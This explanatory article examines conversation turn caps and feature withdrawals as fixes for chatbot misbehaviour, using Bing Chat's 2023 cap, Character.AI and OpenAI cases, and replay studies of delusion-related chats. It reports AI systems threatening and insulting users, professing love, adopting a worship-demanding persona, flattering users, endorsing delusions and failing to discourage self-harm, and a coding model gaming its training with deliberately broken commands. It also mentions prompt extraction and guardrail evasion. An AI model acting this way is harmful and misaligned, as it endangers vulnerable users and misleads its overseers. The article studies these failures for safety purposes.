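# Conversation length caps and feature restrictions as remedies for misbehaving chatbots

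## What a length cap or a withdrawn feature changes

A conversation length cap limits how long a person can talk with a chatbot before having to start over. A feature restriction removes an ability or mode of use from a chatbot, for everyone or for one group of users. Companies have used both when a released chatbot behaved badly. In February 2023 Microsoft limited Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, to five exchanges per conversation, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge*. In November 2025 Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters, stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended conversations with those characters, as Fortune (2025) reported.

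A company can cap conversation length or withdraw a feature without changing the language model that writes the replies. How much that matters depends on how the chatbot produces a reply.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model is a program that continues text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes such a model as a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus the code that uses them. At first, the model's predictions of how a sentence continues are close to random. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over millions of sentences, until the predictions are good. The trained model writes a reply one word at a time, predicting at each step what is likely to come next. Several words are usually plausible and the choice is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

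The weights therefore determine how probable each reply is, but not which one the model gives. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses p_θ(u | c) for the probability of the next utterance u given the context c, where θ stands for the weights. The context is all the text the model reads before it writes, meaning the conversation so far and any text the company adds, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see).

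A chatbot's behaviour can change because its weights, θ, change or because its context, c, does. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares the two. The researchers trained a model on twenty facts, one after another, then questioned it without showing it the facts, so any effect of the training had to come from the weights. They also questioned the original model, without this training, and supplied the relevant fact in the prompt. Supplying a fact this way leaves the weights unchanged, and the fact has no influence once the prompt omits it.

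Training comes in two phases. Pre-training teaches the model to predict text of every kind, which took months for a model like GPT-4, according to an older OpenAI explainer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, liken the result to an author who can write many different characters. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing systems, then has it respond to prompts, scores the responses, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, though not certain. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one of those characters, though they are unsure how complete this account is. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines how reliably a model stays in that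 character.

A chatbot's weights usually don't change after release. *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains that most developers of agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks) deploy a frozen model because continual updates cost too much and add too much complexity. A frozen model cannot learn from its own use. The programmer Simon Willison notes that every ChatGPT server loads an identical model file, which never changes while people chat. So if one user coaxes a chatbot into behaving strangely, this doesn't affect the next user, though the company may keep the conversation and train a later model on it.

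### One conversation, six turns

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. A session is one conversation, which starts with an empty history and ends when the history is cleared. The model retains nothing between turns, and OpenAI's guide for developers calls each request "independent and stateless". The software around the model therefore resends the earlier messages with every new one. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same cycle for its Claude models, in which the input to each turn is the whole history plus the new message, and the reply then becomes part of the next turn's input.

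Suppose a user asks a chatbot to tidy a cover letter for a job application. At turn 1, the model's input is just the system prompt and this request, and its reply is courteous and a little bland. Over the next few turns, the user complains about the blandness, pastes in a rejection from another employer, and asks the chatbot to talk like a brutally honest friend, which it does at turn 5. At turn 6, the user asks, "Is it even worth applying?"

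By the sixth turn, the model's input contains the system prompt, six user messages and five of its own replies, whereas at the first turn it contained only the system prompt and one user message. The added messages include the rejection, the request for brutality and a brutal answer, so the next reply is likely to be brutal too.

Suppose instead that the product clears the history after turn 5, and the user types the same question into an empty session. The model's input is now only the system prompt and one sentence about applying for something. Without the earlier messages about the letter, the job and the honest friend, its reply will probably be a question about what the application is for. The reset changes the model's input but not its weights, which were also the same at turns 1 and 6.

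The reset is not permanent. If the user had copied the first five turns into the new session, the model would have received almost the same text as before, and the probabilities of its possible replies would have been close to the old ones. They would not have matched exactly, because the pasted history would have arrived as one long user message. A developer who calls the model directly supplies the message history, and so can reproduce the old context word for word and get the same distribution of replies, whatever limit the consumer product imposes.

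A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. For Anthropic's recent models, that is up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). When a conversation exceeds this limit, the software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, so late in a very long session the model may no longer have access to the original opening messages.

The other complication is cross-session memory, which carries information from earlier sessions into a new one. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations unless the user opts out; OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes new conversations as building on earlier ones. When the job applicant opens a new chat, the software might already have given the model their preference for brutal honesty. Deleting the old chat may not help, because, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*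 explains, a saved memory can remain after the conversation it came from is gone. A company that caps session length for safety therefore has to decide what its memory function may carry into the next session.

### Four kinds of limit

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails it operates under, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. A chatbot can be divided the same way. Limits on a product leave the model unchanged and alter one or more of the other three parts.

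A length cap changes the harness, specifically the code that assembles the context. A turn cap limits the number of turns in a session, after which the user must start again with an empty history. This rules out contexts that take many turns to build, but does nothing about a context that is harmful at the first message. A daily allowance of turns, even when a company announces it together with a turn cap, limits how much a person uses the product. Without a reset, a single conversation can continue until the allowance runs out.

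Removing a feature changes the model's tools or instructions. If a company disconnects an image generator, the model can still describe a picture, but no software turns the description into a picture. If the company withdraws a mode, such as a selectable personality, it deletes the text that put the model into that mode. Either way, the context also changes, since descriptions of available tools are part of what the model reads.

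Excluding a group changes who can reach the model. The company makes this change in its account system and in age assurance, the methods it uses to estimate or verify a user's age. The contexts and replies stay the same for everyone still admitted, including a 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult.

Reminders and time limits act on the user. A notice beside the conversation that an hour has passed does not change the model's input. A daily time limit interrupts the session, but if the chat history remains, the conversation resumes the next day at the same length. According to Fortune, Character.AI used a daily limit, initially two hours, in the weeks before its ban on under-18s took effect.

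The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) groups safeguards by whether they apply in training, at deployment or in monitoring afterwards, and describes how developers combine them so that the others still work if one fails. All four kinds of limit apply at deployment and leave the model's weights unchanged.

### Two questions for anyone judging a limit

The division between context and weights can be written as a sum over all the contexts that might arise:

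P(harmful reply) = Σ P(c) × p_θ(harmful reply | c)

P(c) is how often a context c comes up in the product, and the second factor is how likely the model is to reply harmfully when it does. A limit acts on the first factor and retraining on the second. Someone judging a limit has to ask whether it prevents the harmful contexts and what the model would do if they arose anyway.

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this trivial fault to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's output. This is consistent with the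 earlier figures, since total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds if the users who lost Nerdy had received replies with the ordinary rate of goblins.

The remaining third points to the second factor. During training, OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. Some of the model's own outputs then went into the training data for later models. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never offered with the Nerdy personality, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. In its coding product, OpenAI resorted to another measure that left the weights unchanged, instructing the model to avoid mentioning the creatures. It also published a command that removes this instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

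A verbal tic that began with a misplaced reward is weak evidence of how often such behavior persists in more serious cases. It does show that withdrawing a feature can pass the first test without settling the second.

Conversation length also directly affects safety behaviour, where the stakes are higher. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages may give an answer that breaks its safeguards. The company says that its safety training "may degrade" as the exchange grows. The model's weights stay the same during the exchange while the context gets longer. A turn cap would keep most users from reaching contexts of that length, but the model would still be disposed to answer badly in them. This could still affect users who rebuilt the context by hand, and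 users of any other product that ran the same model without a cap.

How much a model's bad disposition matters in practice depends on how well the limit holds. The disposition does no damage if the harmful contexts cannot arise, but users will encounter it if they can get around the limit or the company eventually lifts it. A cap also keeps long conversations out of the company's records, so after a few months the company can learn little from ordinary use about how the model behaves in them.

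### Why limits come first

The main attraction of caps and feature restrictions is speed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The rollout finished on a Friday. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version does change the weights, but it is quick only because the old weights already exist. A company with a new product may have no suitable earlier version to restore.

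Making new weights takes longer than capping conversations or withdrawing a feature. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, roughly one every ten weeks, each with fresh post-training. An emergency could shorten that schedule. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they shipped retrained weights for a coding model as often as every five hours, using real users' reactions as the training signal.

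This method suits coding because whether a programmer keeps an edit is a fair sign of its quality. Even so, Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those examples without penalising them. The signal is even less reliable in conversation. OpenAI suspects that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped produce the flattery, and a faster loop built on the same ratings could have made it worse.

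Retraining also requires knowing what caused the misbehavior. OpenAI first clearly noticed the goblins in November 2025 but did not connect them to the Nerdy personality until after GPT-5.4 appeared. By the time it found the root cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5. A company can impose a limit before it knows the cause, as long as it knows which conversations tend to go wrong.

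## Setting a turn cap: Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft capped the length of Bing Chat conversations ten days after releasing a preview to people on a waiting list on 7 February 2023, and two days after its chief technology officer admitted he did not know why the chatbot had gone wrong. Microsoft had presented the new Bing as a "copilot for the web", a search engine that could also hold a conversation and write text. Within about a week of the release, testers were publishing conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or professed its love.

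### Ten days from launch to cap

On 15 February Microsoft reviewed the first week in a blog post. Much of the news was good, with 71% of testers giving the answers a thumbs-up. But Microsoft had found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, and users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or outside its intended tone. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions, which could lead to a style Microsoft had not intended. The company thought users would have to prompt the model a lot before it copied their tone, so most people would never see this happen.

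That day, Microsoft was considering a tool for clearing the conversation and finer control over tone, both milder remedies than a cap. It also thanked testers for probing the service's limits, in a few cases with two-hour sessions.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had held a two-hour session with the chatbot the night before. The Irish Times also ran his column about it, as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023). Roose deliberately steered the chatbot away from search and towards personal subjects, and it eventually wrote that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. The next day he interviewed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Scott said that the vast majority of test conversations had been shorter and more focused, and that the length and range of this one might have contributed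 to the odd replies. He could not explain the declarations of love. He said Microsoft might experiment with limiting conversation lengths.

The cap followed on Friday 17 February, when Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the product prompted the user to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the context. Microsoft said it made the change because long sessions caused confusion, and no longer mentioned tone. The omission matters because a reset removes confusion that has built up over a long session but does less about tone, which a user can set in one message.

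### Why five turns, if the trouble began at fifteen

Microsoft had reported trouble at 15 questions but set the cap at 5, and it did not explain the gap. Its stated reason for choosing 5 was that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Five was therefore roughly the lowest cap that most people would not notice. The company had not published any measurement of how often the chatbot misbehaved at turn 5, 10 or 15.

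A Microsoft spokesperson gave slightly fuller figures to Ars Technica, which published them in *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy*. Of all sessions so far, 90% had fewer than 15 messages and less than 1% had 55 or more. Microsoft had defined a turn but not a message, so 15 messages could be 7 to 8 turns if the chatbot's replies count, or 15 turns if only the user's messages do. Either way, every session with 15 or more messages had gone past five turns, so the cap would have cut short at least a tenth of sessions.

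The two readings differ more on what share of sessions reached the 15 questions at which Microsoft reported problems. If "messages" means only user messages, the share is about a tenth. If it includes replies, 15 questions correspond to about 30 messages, and the share is between 1% and 10%. Many long sessions may have been uneventful, so neither share measures the rate of misbehaviour.

Yusuf Mehdi, the corporate vice president in charge of the product, later wrote in *The New Bing and Edge* that testers had averaged about three chats per session over the first month, with more than 45 million chats in total. Caps were in force for about two-thirds of that month and would have lowered the average, so it does not independently support a cap of five.

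There were reasons to set the cap well below 15. That figure came from a week of observation, and a company that knows little about when a chatbot starts to misbehave may want a wide margin. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* pointed out that a low cap also hinders deliberate misuse, because people had been getting past the chatbot's guardrails with a series of crafted prompts, which is much harder in five messages. In some of the published incidents, the chatbot had gone wrong long before the fifteenth question.

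### How many turns the incidents took

Roose's conversation is the best documented. Sean McGregor's *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (2023) reproduces the 61-turn transcript with a commentary. Roose began by asking the chatbot for its name, its internal code name and its operating instructions. At turn 3 he guessed the code name, Sydney, and the chatbot in effect confirmed it by asking how he knew. At turn 5, which would have been the last if the cap had been in force, he asked to see its rules and it refused.

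The next nine turns were mostly friendly questions about the chatbot's abilities, feelings and experiences. At turn 15 Roose introduced Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the personality that a person represses. The chatbot first answered cautiously, but he asked it to be "as unfiltered as possible", and at turn 16 it wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. At turn 21 it began a list of destructive acts, which a separate safety filter deleted from the screen. When Roose pressed it to continue at turn 27, it called him pushy and manipulative, and a turn later it told him to go away. It declared its love for him at turn 44.

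The late part of the transcript supports Microsoft's remark about repetition. From turn 52 to turn 58, the chatbot ended all seven replies with the same three questions, asking whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it. At turn 59 he asked for help buying a rake, and the chatbot gave him a sensible list of things to consider. Two turns later it was writing about love again. The change of subject had interrupted the behaviour but not ended it, as one would expect if the earlier declarations, still in the context, were helping to produce it. Roose could have cleared the conversation at that point to see what happened, and he mentions considering it, but he kept going.

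Willison (2023), in *Bing*, collected three shorter incidents, two from Reddit posts. Willison was reasonably confident that the Reddit conversations were genuine because they resembled many other examples from the same week.

One user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, and then insisted that the year was 2022. The conversation ran to at least 12 turns, counting the opening questions Willison describes and the highlights he prints. The chatbot stayed polite until about the eighth turn, when it accused the user of wasting its time. At the end it demanded an apology or a change of subject. A five-turn cap would have prevented the rudeness but not the factual error, which had appeared by the second turn.

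Another user, in a conversation short enough to fit within the cap, asked whether the chatbot could remember their previous session. It said it could but produced an empty box. When the user pointed this out, at turn 3 of the conversation as posted, it wrote that something was wrong with its memory and asked for help. By turn 4 it was describing itself as sad and scared, and by turn 5 it was asking why it had to be Bing Search.

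Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had published Bing Chat's confidential instructions. He then asked it what it knew about him and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. It answered that its rules were more important, that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. The reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing", an introduction that the leaked instructions allow only at the beginning of a conversation. The threat therefore almost certainly came in the first turn, and a turn cap could not have prevented it.

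Von Hagen's exchange shows that troublesome material can also enter the context through a web search. Before replying, the chatbot searched for his name and found his posts about its instructions. Clearing the conversation history would not have kept it from finding them again the next time he asked.

The turn count is unknown for one of the most widely reported cases, in which the chatbot compared Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press to Hitler. The AP's story, carried by the Arizona Daily Star, described a long-running conversation that became more hostile as O'Brien asked the chatbot to explain itself. In a US public radio interview carried by WFAE (2023), O'Brien said the insults began after he asked whether Microsoft should pull the plug on the chatbot. The conversation's length and its subject are both plausible causes, and without the full text it is impossible to tell whether the hostility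 began before or after the fifth turn.

Neither of Microsoft's explanations fits these cases well. The chatbot understood the *Avatar* user's question but got the date wrong and kept defending its answer. It became rude while the user was still insistent but civil, so it was not copying the user's tone. Roose's manner was friendly too, although his subject invited dark answers. McGregor's broader explanation is that the chatbot, like an improvising actor, builds on whatever premise the conversation has given it. That premise can come from the user's tone, the subject, the chatbot's own earlier replies or the hidden instructions, and it can take sixteen turns to establish or just one.

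### The changes that came with the cap

Public accounts at the time attributed much of the change in Bing's behavior to the cap. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had curbed the chatbot's emotional language mostly by limiting the length and time of conversations. But Microsoft had made other changes too. Popular Science listed three restrictions that appeared on the same Friday: the daily limit, the session limit and a ban on discussing the chatbot itself. Ars Technica also found that Bing would no longer talk about itself or its feelings.

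On 22 February a Bloomberg reporter tested the new restrictions, describing the results in *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings*, published by the South China Morning Post. After the reporter thanked the chatbot for being cheerful, Bing suggested follow-up questions, including how it felt about being a search engine. When the reporter clicked on that one, the chatbot replied that it preferred not to continue. The reporter then asked whether they had said something wrong and got several blank replies. Mentioning "Sydney" also ended conversations. A Microsoft spokesperson said only that the company had updated the service "several times" and would keep tuning its "techniques and limits".

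Microsoft may also have made other changes without announcing them. Windows Latest's *Microsoft Bing Chat update* (2023) found that some abilities, including creating questionnaires, had disappeared after server-side updates. Outsiders could not tell whether the company had also rewritten the hidden instructions, adjusted the safety filter or replaced the model.

Comparing the incidents with the two best-known restrictions gives a rough idea of what each could have done.

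| Incident | Turn at which the trouble began | Would a 5-turn cap have prevented it? | Would a ban on discussing itself have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to von Hagen | 1, almost certainly | No | Probably |
| Distress over lost memory | 3 | No | Probably |
| Argument over the year | About 8 | Yes, except for the factual error | Probably not |
| Roose's conversation | 16 | Yes | Probably |
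| Insults to O'Brien | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |

In Roose's case the ban would have taken effect before the cap, because he typed the name Sydney in his third message. The argument over the year is the only case in which the cap would have done something the ban would not. The cap could not have prevented cases like von Hagen's, so it does not explain why there were no new ones. These are estimates of how the two restrictions would have affected conversations with the old version of the product, and they assume that the ban worked reliably.

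The fall in disturbing reports after 17 February therefore shows that the package worked, at least for a while, but not how much the cap contributed. The fall may also exaggerate the package's effect, because journalists had less reason to look for more disturbing conversations once they had published the most striking ones, and the number of reports doesn't measure how often such conversations happened. Microsoft could have learned more by applying the cap to some testers and the ban on self-discussion to others, then comparing the replies. This would have left part of the preview group without one of the protections for a few days, which is a serious drawback in an emergency. A safer option was to keep the five-turn cap for everyone in public while running long conversations internally, with each of the other restrictions switched on and off. Controlled tests of conversation length use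 a similar method.

### Raising the cap

Microsoft began to relax the limits after four days. On 21 February, it raised them to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, announcing the change in its post *The new Bing and Edge*. The company attributed the original cap to a "handful of cases" in which long sessions had confused the model, and said that many testers wanted longer conversations back. It also promised a choice of tone, from Precise to Creative, reviving an idea from the first-week review.

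The daily limit went up faster than the session limit. Microsoft raised it to 100 on 24 February, as Neowin reported in *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, and stopped counting ordinary searches towards it. Having counted them at all suggests that Microsoft had put the limits together hastily. Microsoft also added a turn counter with a coloured signal below each reply, because users had found it hard to tell when they would have to start over.

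By early March the usual limits were 8 turns per session and 120 per day, according to a post by Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, that Neowin quoted. On 8 March Mehdi announced a limit of 10 per session, with the daily limit still at 120, Digital Trends reported. The limits later rose to 15 and 150 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*), and on 1 June to 30 and 300 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*), six times their levels fifteen weeks earlier.

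The executives gave only general reasons for these increases. Parakhin wrote that the 8-turn limit seemed to be "holding up fine", and Mehdi cited the engineers' steady progress on the quality of the experience. Neither published how often the chatbot misbehaved at each conversation length before or after a change. Raising a cap in small steps is sensible because a company can stop at the first bad sign, but it works only if someone tracks how often the chatbot misbehaves.

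Parakhin's message was an apology for a mistake that had briefly dropped the session limit from 8 turns back to 6. Comparing that period with the days before and after would probably have revealed little, because the behaviour was rare and the limits differed by only two turns.

A cap of 30 turns left room for the parts of Roose's conversation in which the chatbot wished to be alive, listed destructive acts in a message that was then deleted, and replied angrily at turns 27 and 28, but not for its declaration of love. A session could also run to twice the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first reported trouble. So if the chatbot no longer behaved this way by June, the cap was not the main reason. Microsoft had said in February that it was improving the model while it worked on the limits, and the chatbot was also ending conversations itself.

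### Complaints, and reports from before and after the cap

Testers complained about the restrictions at once. Some told Microsoft that longer conversations helped them search. Others missed the chatbot's personality and argued, Popular Science reported, that its eccentricities had made it interesting. Microsoft had described "social entertainment" as an unexpected use that suited the product two days before it imposed the restrictions, which made that use difficult.

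Complaints continued after the cap had become generous. In August 2023, Windows Latest's *Bing Chat downgrade* (2023) described a recent spike in replies declining to continue the conversation. In one test, the message "Bard is better than you", a reference to Google's rival chatbot, ended the session. Ending a chat at the first provocation can leave a user with fewer turns than a five-turn cap would. Microsoft had loosened the cap for everyone but still cut chats short because of what users wrote.

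Evidence from before the launch casts doubt on Microsoft's claim that the problem was a surprise. The company wrote on 21 February that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate sessions. Mehdi told public radio, in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), that there had been a handful of incidents among what had become a million testers, and that Microsoft had not expected hours-long personal conversations. But Popular Science reported that Microsoft had publicly tested a version of the chatbot in India in 2022, and online records suggest that it had received similar complaints by that November. The technology blogger René Walter drew attention to the complaints, followed by Gary Marcus, a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. Jacob Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends, checked the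 history of one such support-forum post and found that nobody had edited the question or the replies since they were posted. The complaints do not establish how common the behaviour was, but they suggest that Microsoft could have investigated before February.

The most prominent later recurrence came in February 2024, when the product was called Copilot. Users posted replies in which it named itself SupremacyAGI, claimed to control the world's networks and demanded worship. In the prompt that circulated with these replies, the user supplied the premise by objecting to the chatbot's new name, SupremacyAGI, and to being legally required to worship it. Microsoft called this an exploit and added precautions. A single message was enough to trigger the behavior, so no session cap would have prevented it. The episode shows that a chatbot from the same company could still take up a menacing character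 when a user offered it one. Because the product had changed a great deal in a year, it does not show that the disposition behind the 2023 conversations had survived in the weights.

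## Testing whether conversation length causes the misbehaviour

Microsoft blamed long sessions for Bing Chat's behaviour after observing for one week where problems arose. OpenAI made a similar diagnosis on 26 August 2025, warning that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. It wrote that it had "learned over time" that this happens, but it gave no failure rates for conversations of different lengths and no experiment on the cause.

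A company with records of millions of conversations can easily notice if its chatbot misbehaves more often in long ones. But those records alone cannot show that length is the cause, because long conversations differ from short ones in several other ways.

### What else differs in a long conversation

Long conversations contain more replies and therefore more chances for a bad one. If 1% of replies were bad at every point in a conversation, about 5% of five-turn conversations and 45% of 60-turn conversations would contain a bad reply. The long ones would look much worse even though the model was no worse at turn 60 than at turn 1. A test therefore has to compare rates per reply.

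The topic differs too. Practical requests, such as finding a cinema, rarely take sixty turns, so long conversations are more often about feelings, beliefs or relationships, where a chatbot has more ways to go wrong. The users may also differ. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours may be lonely or unwell, or may be trying to make it misbehave, as some of Bing's testers were. Such a person might get worse replies than average from the first turn.

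Misbehaviour can also make conversations longer. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) points to records of real chats in which users expressed attachment to a chatbot or called it sentient, and the chatbot responded in kind. Much longer conversations tended to follow. If misbehaviour keeps people talking, it will be common in long conversations partly because it lengthened them.

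The model's own earlier messages are another possible cause. An early declaration of love stays in the context and makes another more likely. If so, length matters only because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to make the first declaration, and a conversation that opened with one could go wrong immediately.

A controlled test deals with most of these problems by keeping the user's latest message the same and changing what comes before it. The test compares p_θ(harmful reply | h, u), where u is the latest message and h is the history, between a long history and a short or empty one. In Kevin Roose's case, a researcher with access to the model could have sent his turn-59 question about buying a rake many times after the first 58 turns and many times in an empty session. Any consistent difference between the two sets of replies would have come from the history.

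This comparison shows whether clearing the history would help, which a company needs to know before it sets a cap. It does not show that length itself causes the misbehaviour, because clearing 58 turns also removes the talk of shadow selves and the declarations of love. If a few earlier messages are responsible, the company may be able to deal with those instead of capping every conversation, and let long conversations about ordinary subjects continue.

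### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on the chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. Most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o. The researchers selected 589 conversation histories, excerpts of up to 20 messages that clearly showed at least one of 16 behaviours. These included endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest in the user and, on the protective side, discouraging self-harm.

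The researchers then replayed the excerpts to newer models. For each user message, the model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. The researchers scored the reply but did not add it to the conversation, so every model answered the same messages after the same histories. In one excerpt, the user reminds the chatbot of an old promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 replied that the user had made it feel things, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense. The message makes little sense without the conversation before it, so testing single messages would probably not have revealed GPT-5.4's failure.

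To test the effect of length, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 each excerpt along with up to 400 of the messages that had preceded it in the original chat. With 350 added messages, or roughly 175 turns, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when users expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

The 30.0% rate comes from excerpts of up to ten turns rather than fresh conversations, so the result compares fairly short conversations with very long ones. It provides little evidence about what happens between turns 1 and 5, the range that Microsoft's first cap allowed.

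The two percentages also cover different sets of excerpts. The 350-message condition could include only excerpts preceded by at least 350 messages, whereas the 30.0% matches GPT-5.4's rate across all the self-harm excerpts. Excerpts from far into a conversation may be harder for reasons other than length, such as the user being in a worse state by then. The researchers repeated the analysis on a constant set of excerpts for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. There are only 40 self-harm excerpts, from six of the 18 users.

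Moore and colleagues also tried to separate the depth of a conversation from the model's earlier misbehaviour in it. They fitted this equation for each category of behaviour:

P(behaviour) = α + β_d × (N / 100) + β_p × (s / 0.1)

N is the number of added messages, and s is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the same behaviour. β_d therefore estimates the effect of 100 more messages when s stays the same. The estimated effect was an increase of about 6 percentage points for relationship behaviours (such as claiming a unique connection with the user), an increase of about 4 points for delusional behaviours, and a decrease of about 4 points for discouraging harm. The effects on sycophancy and on actively facilitating harm were not distinguishable from zero.

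The researchers conclude that depth has an effect beyond that of the accumulated replies, but their equation supports only the narrower claim that it has an effect beyond that of earlier instances of the same behaviour. The equation does not account for the many other things that accumulate along with N, including the user's beliefs, the names the pair have given each other and the general tone. The estimate of 4 points per 100 messages is therefore the effect of 100 more messages of a particular sort of conversation.

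The sycophancy result is useful because people often blame flattery for these episodes. GPT-5.4 praised or affirmed users in 61.7% of its replies to the relevant excerpts, even without added messages. If sycophancy is as common in a ten-turn conversation as in a 200-turn one, a cap between those lengths will not reduce it. The result for facilitating harm is harder to interpret, because GPT-5.4 almost never did this in the short excerpts and a small increase would have been difficult to detect.

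A scoring problem affects all these figures. GPT-5.1, which judged the replies, read the same history as the model under test. In earlier validation work, this kind of judging matched the majority of human raters about 78% of the time. Ordinary judging errors would not create a trend with conversation length, but a judge that scored differently after reading hundreds of disturbing messages could.

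The rates may not carry over to a real product either. When the researchers replayed the excerpts to GPT-4o, it showed delusional behaviours in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Some of that gap is inevitable, because they had chosen excerpts where the original replies were bad. The rest may reflect what the replay left out, such as ChatGPT's system prompt and its memory of other conversations, so the test may understate the problem. The test could also overstate the problem, because GPT-5.4 had to continue conversations written mostly by an older model and might never have reached that point on its own.

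### The same script for several models

Nicholls and colleagues created a long conversation to compare models. In September 2025 one of them played "Lee", a fictional man with depression who had withdrawn from other people, in a ChatGPT conversation with GPT-5. The conversation ran to 116 turns, or about 30,000 tokens, though the paper doesn't make clear whether a turn is an exchange or a single message. It moved from philosophical speculation to Lee's conviction that reality is a computer simulation. By the end the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee keep a log of the evidence.

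The researchers wrote 12 test messages for Lee to send next. In one he wants to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he wonders about hiding his beliefs from a psychiatrist. They sent each message to five models under three conditions: as the first message of a conversation, after the first 50 turns of the script, and after all 116. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as referring Lee to outside help. The raters did not know which model had written each reply.

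GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 at the first message to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already had a high risk score of 1.65 at the first message, and its further increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

The other two models became safer. GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, and its risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 after the full script. In a few replies at that point, Claude accepted parts of the delusion to argue Lee out of acting on it.

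GPT-5.2's replies to one message, in which Lee asks for experiments to test the simulation theory, show how a longer history can help. When this was the first message, the model rejected the theory but suggested some tests of perception, apparently taking him for a curious sceptic. After 50 turns, it refused and warned him that his interpretations were becoming fixed, because of evidence in the earlier messages that a turn cap would have removed.

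OpenAI has since trained its models to make more use of such evidence. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something else after earlier signs of distress. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so readers cannot tell how often the model still failed. The company also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that restore some of the information that a reset removes by carrying warning signs from one conversation into later ones.

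Because Lee's words were identical for every model, the differences between models must come from the models themselves. The differences between depths are harder to interpret because the last 66 turns are both later and stranger than the first 50, and the researchers write that the effects "cannot be attributed to context length alone". They used a single story and, apart from a small check on two cases, collected one reply per model for each message and depth. The models didn't write their own half of the conversation, so although Claude recovered well from having been Anima, it might never have become Anima if it had written its own replies.

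In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models and kept each model's own replies in its conversation history. The messages came from a simulated user who progressed from odd experiences to psychotic ideas, including some about the AI. Four raters judged when each model began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem.

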